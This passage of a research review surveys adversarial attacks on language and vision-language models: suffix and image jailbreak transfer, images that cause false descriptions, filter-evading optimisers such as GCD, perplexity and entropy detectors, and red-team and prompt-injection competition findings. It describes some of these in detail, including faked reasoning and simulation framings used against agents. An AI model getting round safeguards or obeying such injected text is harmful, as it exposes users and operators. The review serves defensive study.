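Suffixes from two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes optimised only on Vicuna had some effect on Guanaco-7B. The average effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling was zero. Since negative differences counted as zero, this means that none of the suffixes made these models give more harmful replies. The test used the same 25 requests as the optimisation, which made it easier.

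Llama 2, Gemma and Starling had all gone through preference optimisation, in which developers train a model on judgements of which replies are better. Models trained for safety only on example answers were far more vulnerable, even though some of them refused nearly every harmful request that came without a suffix. How often a model refuses harmful requests in ordinary use therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to a transferred suffix.

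Meade and colleagues then optimised suffixes on the preference-trained models themselves, in case the choice of surrogate was the problem. These suffixes didn't transfer consistently either, not even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. But many of them hardly worked on their own surrogates, which suggests the search failed, so their failure on other models isn't evidence about transfer. On the larger Llama 2, they raised the rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average. Of three suffixes optimised on both versions at once, two produced no harmful replies from either.

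The researchers reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They give these results little weight because OpenAI might have patched the models against such strings without saying so. They conclude that most runs of GCG don't find a transferable suffix, and that a suffix that works on one model fails on most others. They don't claim that no transferable suffix exists.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. A few suffixes worked on several closed models in 2023, especially after some selection, but an attacker couldn't count on producing one. The surrogate test in *Risk Under Pressure*, with success rates of 15% and 6%, is consistent with this.

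### Images that jailbreak

Images looked more promising for transfer than text because they are much easier to optimise. Schaeffer and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea, with more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they had built themselves. They optimised images on 30 of the models, one model at a time, and varied the image encoder, the language model, the starting image and the set of harmful requests and answers. Claude 3 Opus scored the replies, and a high score required a reply to be both harmful and of real help to someone with bad intentions.

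Every image jailbroke the model the researchers had optimised it on. This took fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the underlying language model was safety-trained. None of the images worked on any other VLM, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. Optimising on eight VLMs at once didn't improve transfer, even when the researchers continued long after the images jailbroke all eight.

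They then tested nearly identical models to find the point at which transfer would begin. Four VLMs started from identical weights and differed only in whether their training included one or two additional datasets. An image optimised on the model with the least data raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it came from.

In another test, an image was optimised on a VLM after one pass through its training data, then tried on later versions of the same model. The effect faded as training continued. After three passes, the model's score was about 40%, not far above its score of about 30% without an attack.

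A small change in the training procedure stopped transfer completely. Developers can train a VLM's connecting layer and language model together from the start (one stage), or train the connecting layer alone first (two stages). An image optimised on a one-stage model failed on its two-stage counterpart, although both had started from the same weights. A plausible reason is that the two connecting layers learned to translate the encoder's output differently, so the same encoder vectors could become different inputs to the language model.

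The attacks transferred strongly only when the researchers used eight close relatives of the target as surrogates. This brought scores close to the maximum for every target except the two-stage model, on which it had no effect.

These results apply most directly to a company's private copy of an open-weight VLM. An image optimised on the public parent might partly work on the copy, but further training of the copy would make this less likely. An attacker could train several variants of the parent to stand in for the copy, but wouldn't know the company's data or training procedure, and the results for the two-stage model show how much the procedure can matter. For a closed model with no published relatives, the attacker has no comparable model to start from.

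The experiment is limited evidence about closed models because most of the VLMs came from one family of research models, all of them were open, and the images had to work for many different requests. An image made for a single request might behave differently. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they failed to find transferable jailbreaks despite serious efforts, which doesn't prove that none exist. They mention two results that suggest some transfer is possible. Qi and colleagues' images made other models' replies more toxic without fully jailbreaking them, and a later paper claimed transfer between open VLMs under somewhat different conditions.

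### Images that cause a false description

An attacker may only want a model to misidentify what a picture shows. Four papers from 2026 report considerable success at this on closed models. All four optimise an image to change its embeddings in open encoders, without using gradients from the target model.

Yuan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of pictures and tried to alter the first picture in each pair so that a model would describe it as if it were the second. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also used 1,000 pairs for this kind of test, and *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) used 100. In all three studies, the target model described both the altered picture and the second picture, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions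 from 0 to 1. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had an easier goal, since it counted any wrong description as a success.

| Paper | Surrogate encoders | Budget ε | What counts as success | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 3 | 16/255 | Similarity above 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 44.5%; Claude Opus 4.6: 76.8%; Gemini 3 Flash: 50.8% |
| Jia and colleagues | 5 | 16/255 | Similarity of at least 0.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4%; Claude Opus 5: 75.6%; Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |
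| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 8 | 16/255 | Similarity of at least 0.3 | GPT-5: 93%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 64%; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 81% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 8/255 on average | A model judges the description wrong | GPT-5.4: 81.7%; GPT-4o: 80.0%; Gemini 2.0 Flash: 66.8% |

The judge, GPT-4o, could inflate these rates by finding similarities where there are none. Yuan and colleagues' comparison with older attacks provides a rough check. Four of the older attacks, including the embedding matching that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, scored 0% or 1% on all six closed models in the main test, so the judge rarely counted a failed attack as a success there. But the same four attacks scored between 9% and 16% on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, so some of the 28% that Yuan and colleagues' own attack scored on that model may be due to judging errors.

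The older attacks' failure also shows that this kind of transfer is recent. Later methods work better largely because they keep the image from depending too heavily on any one surrogate. Yuan and colleagues smoothed the gradient before each step because they expected its finest detail to be specific to the individual surrogate. They also used momentum, making each step follow a running average of past gradients. Without momentum, their average success rate on three closed models fell from 60% to 38%.

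The number of encoders mattered even more. With one encoder instead of three, Yuan and colleagues' success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 14% on the Gemini model and 23% on the Claude model. To transfer reliably, the attack therefore has to find changes that affect several encoders in the same way, because an image that fools only one public encoder usually fails on closed models.

Jia and colleagues used five surrogates of different kinds and also optimised the image on copies of it with altered brightness and colour balance. Their attack reached 67.2% on GPT-5.4, compared with 44.5% for Yuan and colleagues' attack. They chose some of the settings by trying several values on six closed models and keeping those that worked best. An attacker without this feedback might have chosen worse settings, so the 75.0% average on those six models is probably a little too high.

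Their later test avoids most of this problem. In August 2026 they ran the attack on five newer models that they hadn't used to choose its settings, and it succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, with a low of 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna. These are the strongest results on current closed models, because the test also used a large sample and the stricter threshold.

### Reading the higher figures

The 93% on GPT-5 came from a more lenient test than Jia and colleagues used, so it is less impressive than it looks next to their results. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also assigned three keywords to each target picture and checked how many appeared, at least by implication, in GPT-5's description. At least one appeared in 88% of cases, but two or more appeared in only 35% and all three in 19%. Many of the successes were therefore descriptions that had something in common with the target picture but didn't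 match it closely. The researchers also checked the judge against people on 300 samples and found 93.7% agreement, which supports the scoring but not the choice of a 0.3 threshold.

Small samples add uncertainty. With 100 pairs, Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on the six closed models; with 1,000, it succeeded 75.0% of the time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's figures all come from 100 pairs.

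Their result for an earlier attack is harder to explain. They report that M-Attack, which matches random crops of the picture, succeeds 9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yuan and colleagues measured 42.1% on the same model, and Jia and colleagues measured 42.5%, both with a stricter threshold. The more lenient threshold used here should have raised the figure. The three teams used different encoders and pictures, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on how much better the new attack is on Claude.

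Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested how much an attacker gains by querying the target. Their method covers parts of a picture and checks how a model's description changes, to find where alterations might have the most effect. The figures in the table come from doing this on Qwen3-VL, an open model. Doing it on the target instead, with 121 queries per picture, raised the success rates by only 4 to 6 percentage points, so most of the attack's success didn't depend on access to the target.

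Zhang and colleagues' formula treats their budget of 8/255 as an average across the picture, although they describe it as a limit on every pixel. The formula spreads a fifth of the total evenly and concentrates the rest on the parts that matter most for the picture's description. If those parts made up a quarter of the picture and mattered equally, the formula would allow changes of about 27 levels there and fewer than 2 elsewhere. The changes to the main subject could therefore be larger than in the other three papers.

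### Why false descriptions transfer better

Zhang and colleagues found little overlap between the parts of a picture that mattered most to different models. They took the most important fifth of the patches for each model and, for each pair of models, divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. The result was 0.16 for two image encoders, SigLIP and a large version of CLIP, and 0.11 for LLaVA and the same version of CLIP. Two randomly chosen sets of that size would give 0.11 on average, so the overlap was little or no greater than chance. Patch importance is a crude measure of how a model works, but the low overlap helps explain why an image optimised on one encoder so often fails on another.

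Different image encoders tend to represent similar content in similar ways. They learned from large collections of ordinary pictures, so features that indicate a bird or a car to one encoder are likely to indicate something similar to another. An attacker who wants a false description can therefore add features of a real picture that every model can already describe. Safety training doesn't prevent this, because describing a car is harmless.

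No ordinary picture makes a model stop refusing, so a jailbreak image has no widely shared feature to imitate. The optimisation instead finds vectors that happen to push one particular language model into compliance through one particular connecting layer. Schaeffer and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since even a different order of training broke the attack.

An attack on image description succeeds if the model gives any of the many descriptions close to the target picture, while a jailbreak has to overcome behaviour that the developer deliberately trained and then produce a useful reply.

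In Yuan and colleagues' tests, turning on extended reasoning changed the attack's success rate only slightly, from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. This supports the idea that the error arises before the language model processes the image, since a model that receives vectors representing the wrong picture can reason carefully and still reach the wrong answer.

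None of these papers tested both goals with the same surrogates, targets and methods, so part of the difference could have causes other than the goal. The 2026 attacks use several techniques for improving transfer that took years to develop, and the 2023 version of embedding matching failed almost completely on today's closed models. Someone may yet find comparable techniques for jailbreak images. That would be harder because a closed VLM's language model and connecting layer may not resemble those of any public model, whereas its image encoder has to recognise the same objects as other encoders.

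### Which attacks poor transfer can explain away

Poor transfer is a good explanation for why image jailbreaks are rare on closed models. It is also a good explanation for the rarity of images that make a closed model output an exact link or command, because these attacks also depend on the language model. Bailey and colleagues optimised such images on two VLMs, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that these also failed to transfer.

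Poor transfer makes gradient-based text jailbreaks take more work, but they are still possible. A jailbreaker can try one suffix after another, as Zou and colleagues did with four. But each new suffix requires another search, most searches fail to produce one that transfers, and rewording the request takes almost no effort. Poor transfer and the availability of easier methods therefore together discourage these attacks, and these experiments can't show which matters more.

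Attackers don't need transfer to target products that run on unmodified open-weight models, so poor transfer explains little about how often those products are attacked. If gradient-based attacks on them are just as rare, the reason must be filters, hidden instructions, cost, lack of interest or the ease of other methods.

Imperfect transfer explains even less about why attacks that produce false descriptions are rare. An attacker can open an account with the same closed service and test each image before using it on anyone. If the attacker is free to choose among pictures, finding one that works would take fewer than two tries on average at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 61.4%, and about 100 at a rate of 1%. The moderate success rates in the 2026 papers are therefore high enough for an attacker who can test and select images, even if the attacks would be unreliable for someone with only one attempt.

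The experimental conditions favoured the attacker, however. The researchers sent small pictures (224 by 224 pixels in three of the four papers) directly to the models and asked only for a description. A real product might crop or compress the picture first, or ask a question that depends on details the attack didn't change. Fooling the model also has to benefit the attacker, and one who wants to deceive people as well as software could often use a genuine but misleading photograph instead.

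Attacks that cause false descriptions may also go unrecorded, because an operator who saw a false description would have good reason to assume it was an ordinary model error.

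## Tests of filters and input processing

Most of the experiments so far sent an input straight to a model. In a product, a filter may reject the input, software may reword or resize it, the company's hidden instructions surround it, and another filter may check the reply. An optimised input has to get past all of these and still work. If it had a 70% chance of getting through each of four independent stages, it would get through all four only 24% of the time. Test results also depend heavily on whether the attacker designed the input with the filter in mind.

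### Perplexity and why GCG strings stand out

For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ] ).

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a phrase the probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The average negative natural logarithm is about 1.38, so the perplexity is about 4. The perplexity would be exactly 4 if every token had a probability of 0.25.

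GCG picks tokens that lower the attack loss, which has no term for fluency, so most of them are very improbable given the preceding tokens. Suppose a request has 20 tokens and a perplexity of 30, and the attacker adds 20 tokens with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt is √(30 × 10,000), or about 548, and a filter with a threshold of 500 would reject it. If the attacker instead puts the same suffix after 180 tokens of ordinary text, also with a perplexity of 30, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 54 and it passes. A windowed filter catches this suffix by calculating the perplexity of each short stretch separately, for example every ten tokens, and rejecting the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold.

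### Three simple defences in 2023

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested perplexity filters and two ways of altering prompts on small open chatbots. The attack was a 20-token GCG suffix optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request in AdvBench, so all of those requests would pass without a suffix. With a suffix, at most 1% of prompts passed the plain filter on any of five models, and none passed the windowed filter, which checks the prompt in segments.

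The filters also rejected ordinary prompts. On general instructions from the AlpacaEval collection, the plain filter rejected 6% on average and the windowed filter 9%, with a high of 16% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues consider this rate too high to block every flagged prompt, and suggest passing suspicious prompts to other defences. If one prompt in 10,000 contained an optimised suffix, a windowed filter with a 9% false-alarm rate would raise about 900 false alarms for every real attack.

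Paraphrasing has a second model reword the prompt before the target model receives it. GPT-3.5, which did the rewording here, usually kept the request and dropped the suffix. Retokenisation leaves the text alone but splits it into different tokens, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". The model then no longer receives the exact tokens that the attacker optimised. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench requests:

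| Model | Request alone | With GCG suffix | Suffix, paraphrased | Suffix, retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | – |
| Falcon-7B | 78% | 70% | – | 78% |

Alpaca and Falcon complied with most harmful requests even without the suffix, so only the results for Vicuna and Guanaco are useful for judging the defences. Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on those two models, and retokenisation removed part of it. Retokenisation also made Vicuna slightly more likely to answer harmful requests that had no suffix, perhaps because the model had learned to refuse only requests that were tokenised normally.

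Both methods made the chatbots less useful. Paraphrasing lowered their scores on AlpacaEval by roughly 10% to 15%, partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Retokenisation reduced Vicuna's win rate in the same evaluation from 54% to 48%.

### The first attempts to adapt

Jain and colleagues also tried to beat their own defences. To get past the perplexity filter, they changed GCG's loss to favour fluent suffixes, giving log-perplexity a weight of α and the attack loss a weight of 1 − α. At α = 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. At larger values of α, the attack failed because GCG found few replacements that were both fluent and effective.

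Shorter suffixes made the attack more successful. At α = 0.1, ten-token suffixes had an average success rate of 52%, compared with 32% for 20-token suffixes. The windowed filter passed 32% of the ten-token suffixes and 17% of the longer ones. If passing the filter and jailbreaking the model are independent, the overall success rate rises from about 5% to 17%. Changing one setting tripled the rate, so the first results probably understated what a persistent attacker could have done even with the tools of 2023.

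Paraphrasing was vulnerable to an attacker with the paraphraser's weights. Jain and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser and optimised a prompt that made it output a ten-token adversarial string exactly, which would then have gone to the target model. They expected this to be much harder if the paraphraser's weights were secret. They also tried to get around retokenisation with suffixes made of single characters separated by spaces, but these did no better than the original attack.

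They left open whether better text optimisers would appear, and said that such optimisers could let attackers overcome language models' filters, as attackers had repeatedly done with image classifiers' filters.

### Fluent optimised prompts

*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* presents one such optimiser, GCD. A diffusion language model proposes tokens for 80 blank positions, and GCD chooses among them using a loss with up to three terms: one for the target opening, one for perplexity, and one for the probability that a guard model (a safety classifier such as Llama Guard) will classify the prompt as safe. GCD needs the target model's token probabilities but not its gradients.

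The researchers tested it on 48 harmful requests. They set the perplexity filter to reject 10% of ordinary prompts from real chat logs, and used a small version of Llama Guard as the guard model. A HarmBench classifier judged the replies.

| Target | GCG, no filter | GCG, perplexity filter | GCD, perplexity filter | GCD, guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 0% | 98% | 85% |
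| Mistral-7B | 77% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4% | 0% | 71% | 65% |

The perplexity filter stopped every GCG prompt but made no difference to GCD. GCD's prompts had average perplexities of 44 to 105, below the filter's thresholds of 245 to 536.

GCD had to optimise against the filters to succeed, because fluent proposals alone were not enough. On Llama-3-8B, removing the perplexity term raised the average perplexity from 78 to 949 and cut success under the perplexity filter from 85% to 17%. Removing the guard term cut success under the guard model from 88% to 0%. Testing the guard model only against the version without that term would have wrongly suggested that the model gave complete protection.

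GCG had no such terms in this comparison, so its success rates of zero reflect an attacker who ignores the filter. The experiment also limited each attack to an hour and compressed the target models, which greatly reduced GCG's success. On an uncompressed Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded on 25% of requests, compared with none on the compressed version. The GCD attacker knew the perplexity threshold and could query the guard model freely. The researchers did not test whether GCD's prompts transfer to other models, and few closed services would give an attacker the token probabilities that the method needs.

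### Detectors for fluent attacks

A detector for fluent attacks needs a different signal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, use the entropy of the model's predictions. Perplexity depends on how improbable the actual next token was, whereas entropy measures how widely the model had spread its probabilities before that token arrived:

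H = −(sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log p(v)).

The entropy is 0 if one token is certain and about 6.9 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that entropy tends to rise at the start of an optimised suffix and stay high, even if the suffix reads well.

Their detector first records the entropies while the model reads the company's fixed instructions, and takes the median and typical spread as a baseline. For each token of the user's message, it then calculates Z, the number of spreads by which the entropy exceeds the median, and updates a running total:

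W ← max(0, W + Z).

Suppose Z is 0.5, −1, 0.3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 for seven successive tokens. The total is then 0.5, 0, 0.3, 1.3, 2.3, 3.3 and 4.3. With a threshold of 4, the detector raises an alarm at the seventh token. The total was last zero at the second token, so the detector estimates that the suffix began at the third. After a brief spike in Z, the total would soon have fallen back to zero.

The main test used 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attack methods, including GCG, and 1,012 ordinary prompts chosen to match the perplexity of the fluent attacks. In random pairs of one attack and one ordinary prompt, the detector scored the attack higher 82% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. Whole-prompt perplexity scored the attack higher only about half the time, an inevitable result of the matching. The best windowed filter scored the attack higher 77% to 91% of the time.

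In a smaller test, the entropy detector caught 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of ordinary prompts, while a windowed perplexity filter caught 82% and flagged 37%. These ordinary prompts were deliberately difficult, so the false-alarm rates on normal traffic could be much lower. On ordinary prompts with about three times the perplexity of the attacks, the entropy detector's false-alarm rate fell to 18%, but the windowed filter's rose to 99%.

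Guard models were more precise. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks, an early version of Llama Guard caught 85% of the attacks and, judging from its reported precision, flagged about 1% of the ordinary prompts. It took about half a second per prompt on an expensive processor. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore suggest using their detector to decide which prompts the guard needs to check. This cut calls to the guard by up to 42% with no loss in overall accuracy.

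The entropy detector did less well on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers set its threshold without one family of attacks and then tested it on that family, it no longer outperformed windowed perplexity at the standard setting. They acknowledge that an attacker might try to keep the entropy steady, but they did not test this. They also did not test GCD, whose prompts could be harder to detect because GCD writes the whole prompt instead of adding a suffix to an ordinary request.

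### What processing does to a pixel pattern

Products often alter pictures for ordinary reasons, such as saving space or fitting the size an image encoder accepts. Shrinking a picture removes fine patterns an attacker has added but leaves coarse ones. For example, suppose software halves a picture's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. If an attacker has raised two of the four by eight levels and lowered the other two by eight, the changes cancel, whereas a change that raises all four survives.

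JPEG compression has a similar effect. It describes each small block of the picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and stores the fine ones less precisely, so rounding may erase a faint, fine change. Cropping removes part of the adversarial pattern and moves the rest. Many encoders divide a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so even a shift of a few pixels changes what each patch contains. An attacker who doesn't know the product's encoder also doesn't know the grid size or the picture's final size.

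The standard answer is to optimise for many possible alterations at once. If T is a randomly chosen alteration, such as a crop followed by a change of size, the attacker solves

minimise the average over T of loss(θ, T(x + δ), y*), subject to the budget.

At each step, the attacker draws new alterations and computes the gradient through them. Over many steps, changes that help under most alignments add up, while those that help under only one tend to cancel. JPEG's rounding has no useful derivative, but the attacker can ignore it in the backward pass. The resulting pattern takes more computation to find and may be easier to see. M-Attack's random crops and Jia and colleagues' brightness changes are meant to improve transfer, but they also give the pattern some resistance to processing.

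Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested their attack with eight kinds of processing on 50 images, using their lenient threshold for a match with the target picture:

| Processing | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG, three quality levels | 90–94% | 90–96% |
| Resizing to 512 or 768 pixels | 90–92% | 94–96% |
| Random noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median of neighbouring pixels | 78% | 64% |
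| Average of neighbouring pixels | 62% | 56% |

With 50 images, each image counts for two percentage points, so the small differences for JPEG and resizing mean little. The resizing test was also easy for the attacker because it enlarged the images, from 224 pixels wide to 512 or 768, and enlarging doesn't average away fine detail as shrinking does. None of the eight tests involved cropping.

Noise and smoothing weakened the attacks more, particularly on a stricter measure. The share of GPT-5's descriptions that contained all three keywords for the target picture fell from 24% to between 6% and 10%. But these attacks weren't optimised to survive smoothing, and a failed attack doesn't mean the model described the original picture correctly. A company would also need to know how much smoothing worsens descriptions of unaltered pictures, especially those with small text.

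The researchers also uploaded 100 of their altered images by hand to the ordinary web versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They report an overall success rate of 92%, higher than the average of 79% in their main test of the same models. They don't explain how they selected the 100 images, so they may have picked ones that already worked. Even so, whatever processing these websites applied did not reliably destroy the pattern.

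### How much filters can explain

Filters can explain why gradient-based jailbreaks are rarer than plain-language ones only if they stop the gradient-based ones and let the plain-language ones through. Perplexity filters do this. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* reports that PAIR, which has a language model reword the request, succeeded equally often with and without the perplexity filter on all four models. The guard model cut PAIR's success rate to about 10% or less, so it hindered both kinds of attack. A jailbreaker facing a perplexity filter therefore has reason to prefer plain language, and one who still wants an optimised prompt can use a method like GCD, which uses no gradients.

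How often this happens depends on how many products use perplexity filters. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* describes them as commonly deployed but gives no figures. Their false-alarm rates make them unattractive as the only basis for blocking a prompt. A company might use them to flag prompts for review, but it would then have a record of the attempts.

An attacker seems to need knowledge of the system more than computing time to get past the filters tested here. GCD took between 5 and 46 minutes per prompt on one accelerator, no longer than a typical GCG run, even when it had to evade the guard model. But it needed scores from both the target and the filter, which an outsider attacking a closed product usually can't get. A scammer who plants text in an email has an even harder task, because they can't tell from a failure which component caused it.

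A filter that does well against a fixed attack may still fail against someone who adapts to it, as Nasr and colleagues later showed by breaking twelve published defences. Filters can therefore reasonably explain why suffixes copied from a paper fail, but they are a weaker explanation for the absence of determined attackers. They explain even less about images that cause false descriptions, since the compression and resizing in these tests made almost no difference.

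## What red teams and competition entrants use

Red teams look for weaknesses before real attackers find them, and competition entrants win money for attacks that work. Both groups care more about results than method, and they mostly write their attacks in plain language, which suggests that easier methods than gradients are available. But many of them never had the target model's weights, so their choices don't always show what they would have done with that access.

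### Microsoft's experience with products

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. One of the eight lessons Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from this work is that breaking an AI system doesn't require computing gradients. They argue that gradient-based attacks take a lot of computation and require model access that attackers often lack. They add that the model is usually just one part of a product, so the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several parts.

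In one operation, the team used prompt injections in a language with little training data to identify a product's internal Python functions. It then planted instructions that made the product write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The team wrote all these prompts by hand. Gradients might have improved the wording, but the team would still have had to plan the attack. Microsoft's summary of the report also describes a weakness outside the models, an outdated component in a video-processing application that could have let an attacker gain extra system privileges.

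The team also tested a VLM that usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions were laid over an image as text. Anyone with an image editor can make such a picture without knowing the model's weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no success rate, so it isn't clear how this compares with an optimised image.

They also observe that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than adversarial suffixes. This is probably because people can adapt a hand-written prompt when it stops working, but can't fix a string of gibberish without running the search again.

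The report describes the team's experience, not a controlled comparison, and doesn't record how often the team tried gradients or how much time each method took. Lack of access to model weights can't explain all of the team's choices, because the team also tested Microsoft's own Phi-3 models, whose weights are public. The team recommends simple techniques partly because real attackers are more likely to use them. A red team that follows this advice will rarely compute gradients even where they would work, so its methods are not independent evidence of what attackers do.

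### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, whose authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, comes closer to a comparison. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. They used four kinds of attack:

- Gradients: GCG, as its inventors described it.
- Reinforcement learning: a language model writes an attack, sees the target's reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. Training then adjusts the attacking model so that it produces more attempts like the high-scoring ones.
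- Search: a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, a second model scores the results, and the program keeps the best ones along with some variety.
- People: more than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Reinforcement learning also computes gradients, but only those of the attacker's own model, so the attacker doesn't need the target's weights.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Automated attack | Success rate |
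|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search | Above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | Gradients | 96% |
| Added instructions | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training on attacks | Meta-SecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | 90% or more |
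| Filters | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | Search, knowing the defence | 95% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |

(The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's.)

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They chose gradients only for RPO, which adds a protective prompt that its developers had optimised with gradients. The 96% and 98% are the paper's only direct comparison between gradients and another method. The gap is too small to rank the two methods, and the paper doesn't report how much computation each one took.

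Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider gradient methods for text unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly. Two of them, Nasr and Carlini, also co-wrote the paper that introduced GCG. The team didn't test gradient attacks on the other eleven defences, so their verdict draws on the wider record of these attacks.

The high success rates also depend on the model the defence protects. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. The researchers expect a larger budget to raise these figures.

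People and the search attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded against each combination, while the search succeeded against 69% of them within 800 queries. This comparison favours people, because it pools the efforts of many entrants but gives the search only one run per combination. Of the three entrants who tried all 29, the best succeeded against 75% and the other two did worse than the search, so one run of the search was about as good as one committed entrant.

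### Searching for a suffix without a gradient

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, tested how well a search like GCG's works without using the gradient to shortlist tokens. Their method, RAILS, replaces tokens at random, calculates the loss for each candidate and continues from the best one. The attacker needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights.

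On Llama-2-7B, GCG and a basic version of RAILS each had 250,000 evaluations and a 20-token suffix. RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 percentage points) and GCG on 45% (±5), so the gradient made no clear difference in this test. The result covers only one model, and an attacker who has the weights would save almost no computation by leaving the gradient out.

The full version of RAILS reached 80%, mainly because it chooses its final suffix differently. It records every candidate tested and picks 100 of them, half for their low loss and half from different stages of the search. It then tries these on the model and uses a classifier to check which ones produce harmful replies. Checking the replies can therefore matter more than how the search proposes candidates. An attacker using GCG could choose a suffix the same way, so the 80% isn't evidence against using gradients.

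Random search also makes it easier to use several surrogates at once. RAILS adds up the models' losses instead of their gradients, so the models don't have to split text into the same tokens. Nurlanov and colleagues optimised RAILS suffixes on several open-weight models, and these suffixes succeeded on 83% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22% to GPT-4 Turbo. The published figures for GCG are 54%, 13% and 20%.

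RAILS could try up to 20 suffixes per request, which probably accounts for some of its lead. Its percentages all match whole numbers of requests out of 41, so the difference on GPT-4 Turbo is probably a single request. All three targets are old models. Still, an attacker evidently doesn't need a gradient to find an optimised string, so the difficulty of computing gradients is unlikely to be the main reason such strings are rare.

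### What entrants write

LLMail-Inject (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) gave entrants the best opportunity of any competition to use gradients. One of its two target models, Phi-3-medium, had public weights, and the organisers told entrants how the defences worked. Entrants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message that the user hadn't asked for. The 839 participants produced 208,095 different prompts.

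The top-ranked teams often imitated the markers that separate messages in a chat. Others disguised characters, wrote in several languages or added invented conversations about the email. In one successful email, a supposed colleague casually asked for a confirmation to be sent because the boss was angry, and offered pizza and beer in return. Phi-3 was vulnerable even to direct instructions, so entrants attacking it had little reason to optimise their attacks.

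The dataset can't rule out that someone used gradients. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe the prompts as human-written, but a language model sorted them into direct instructions, obfuscation and social engineering, which don't separate optimised strings from other odd-looking text.

The rules also made token forcing difficult. The organisers didn't reveal the exact names of the email tool or its arguments, and they added random characters to the tool's name. Even an entrant with Phi-3's weights therefore couldn't write out the complete command as a target. Asking the assistant to send an email didn't require the exact command, because the assistant already had the tool's name.

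*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action and hide this from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers used language models to identify 27 strategies in the attempts. The most successful was to insert text that looked like the model's own reasoning. The next two were to tell the model to skip its safety checks and to offer it rewards or threaten it with punishment. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Versions of this text worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

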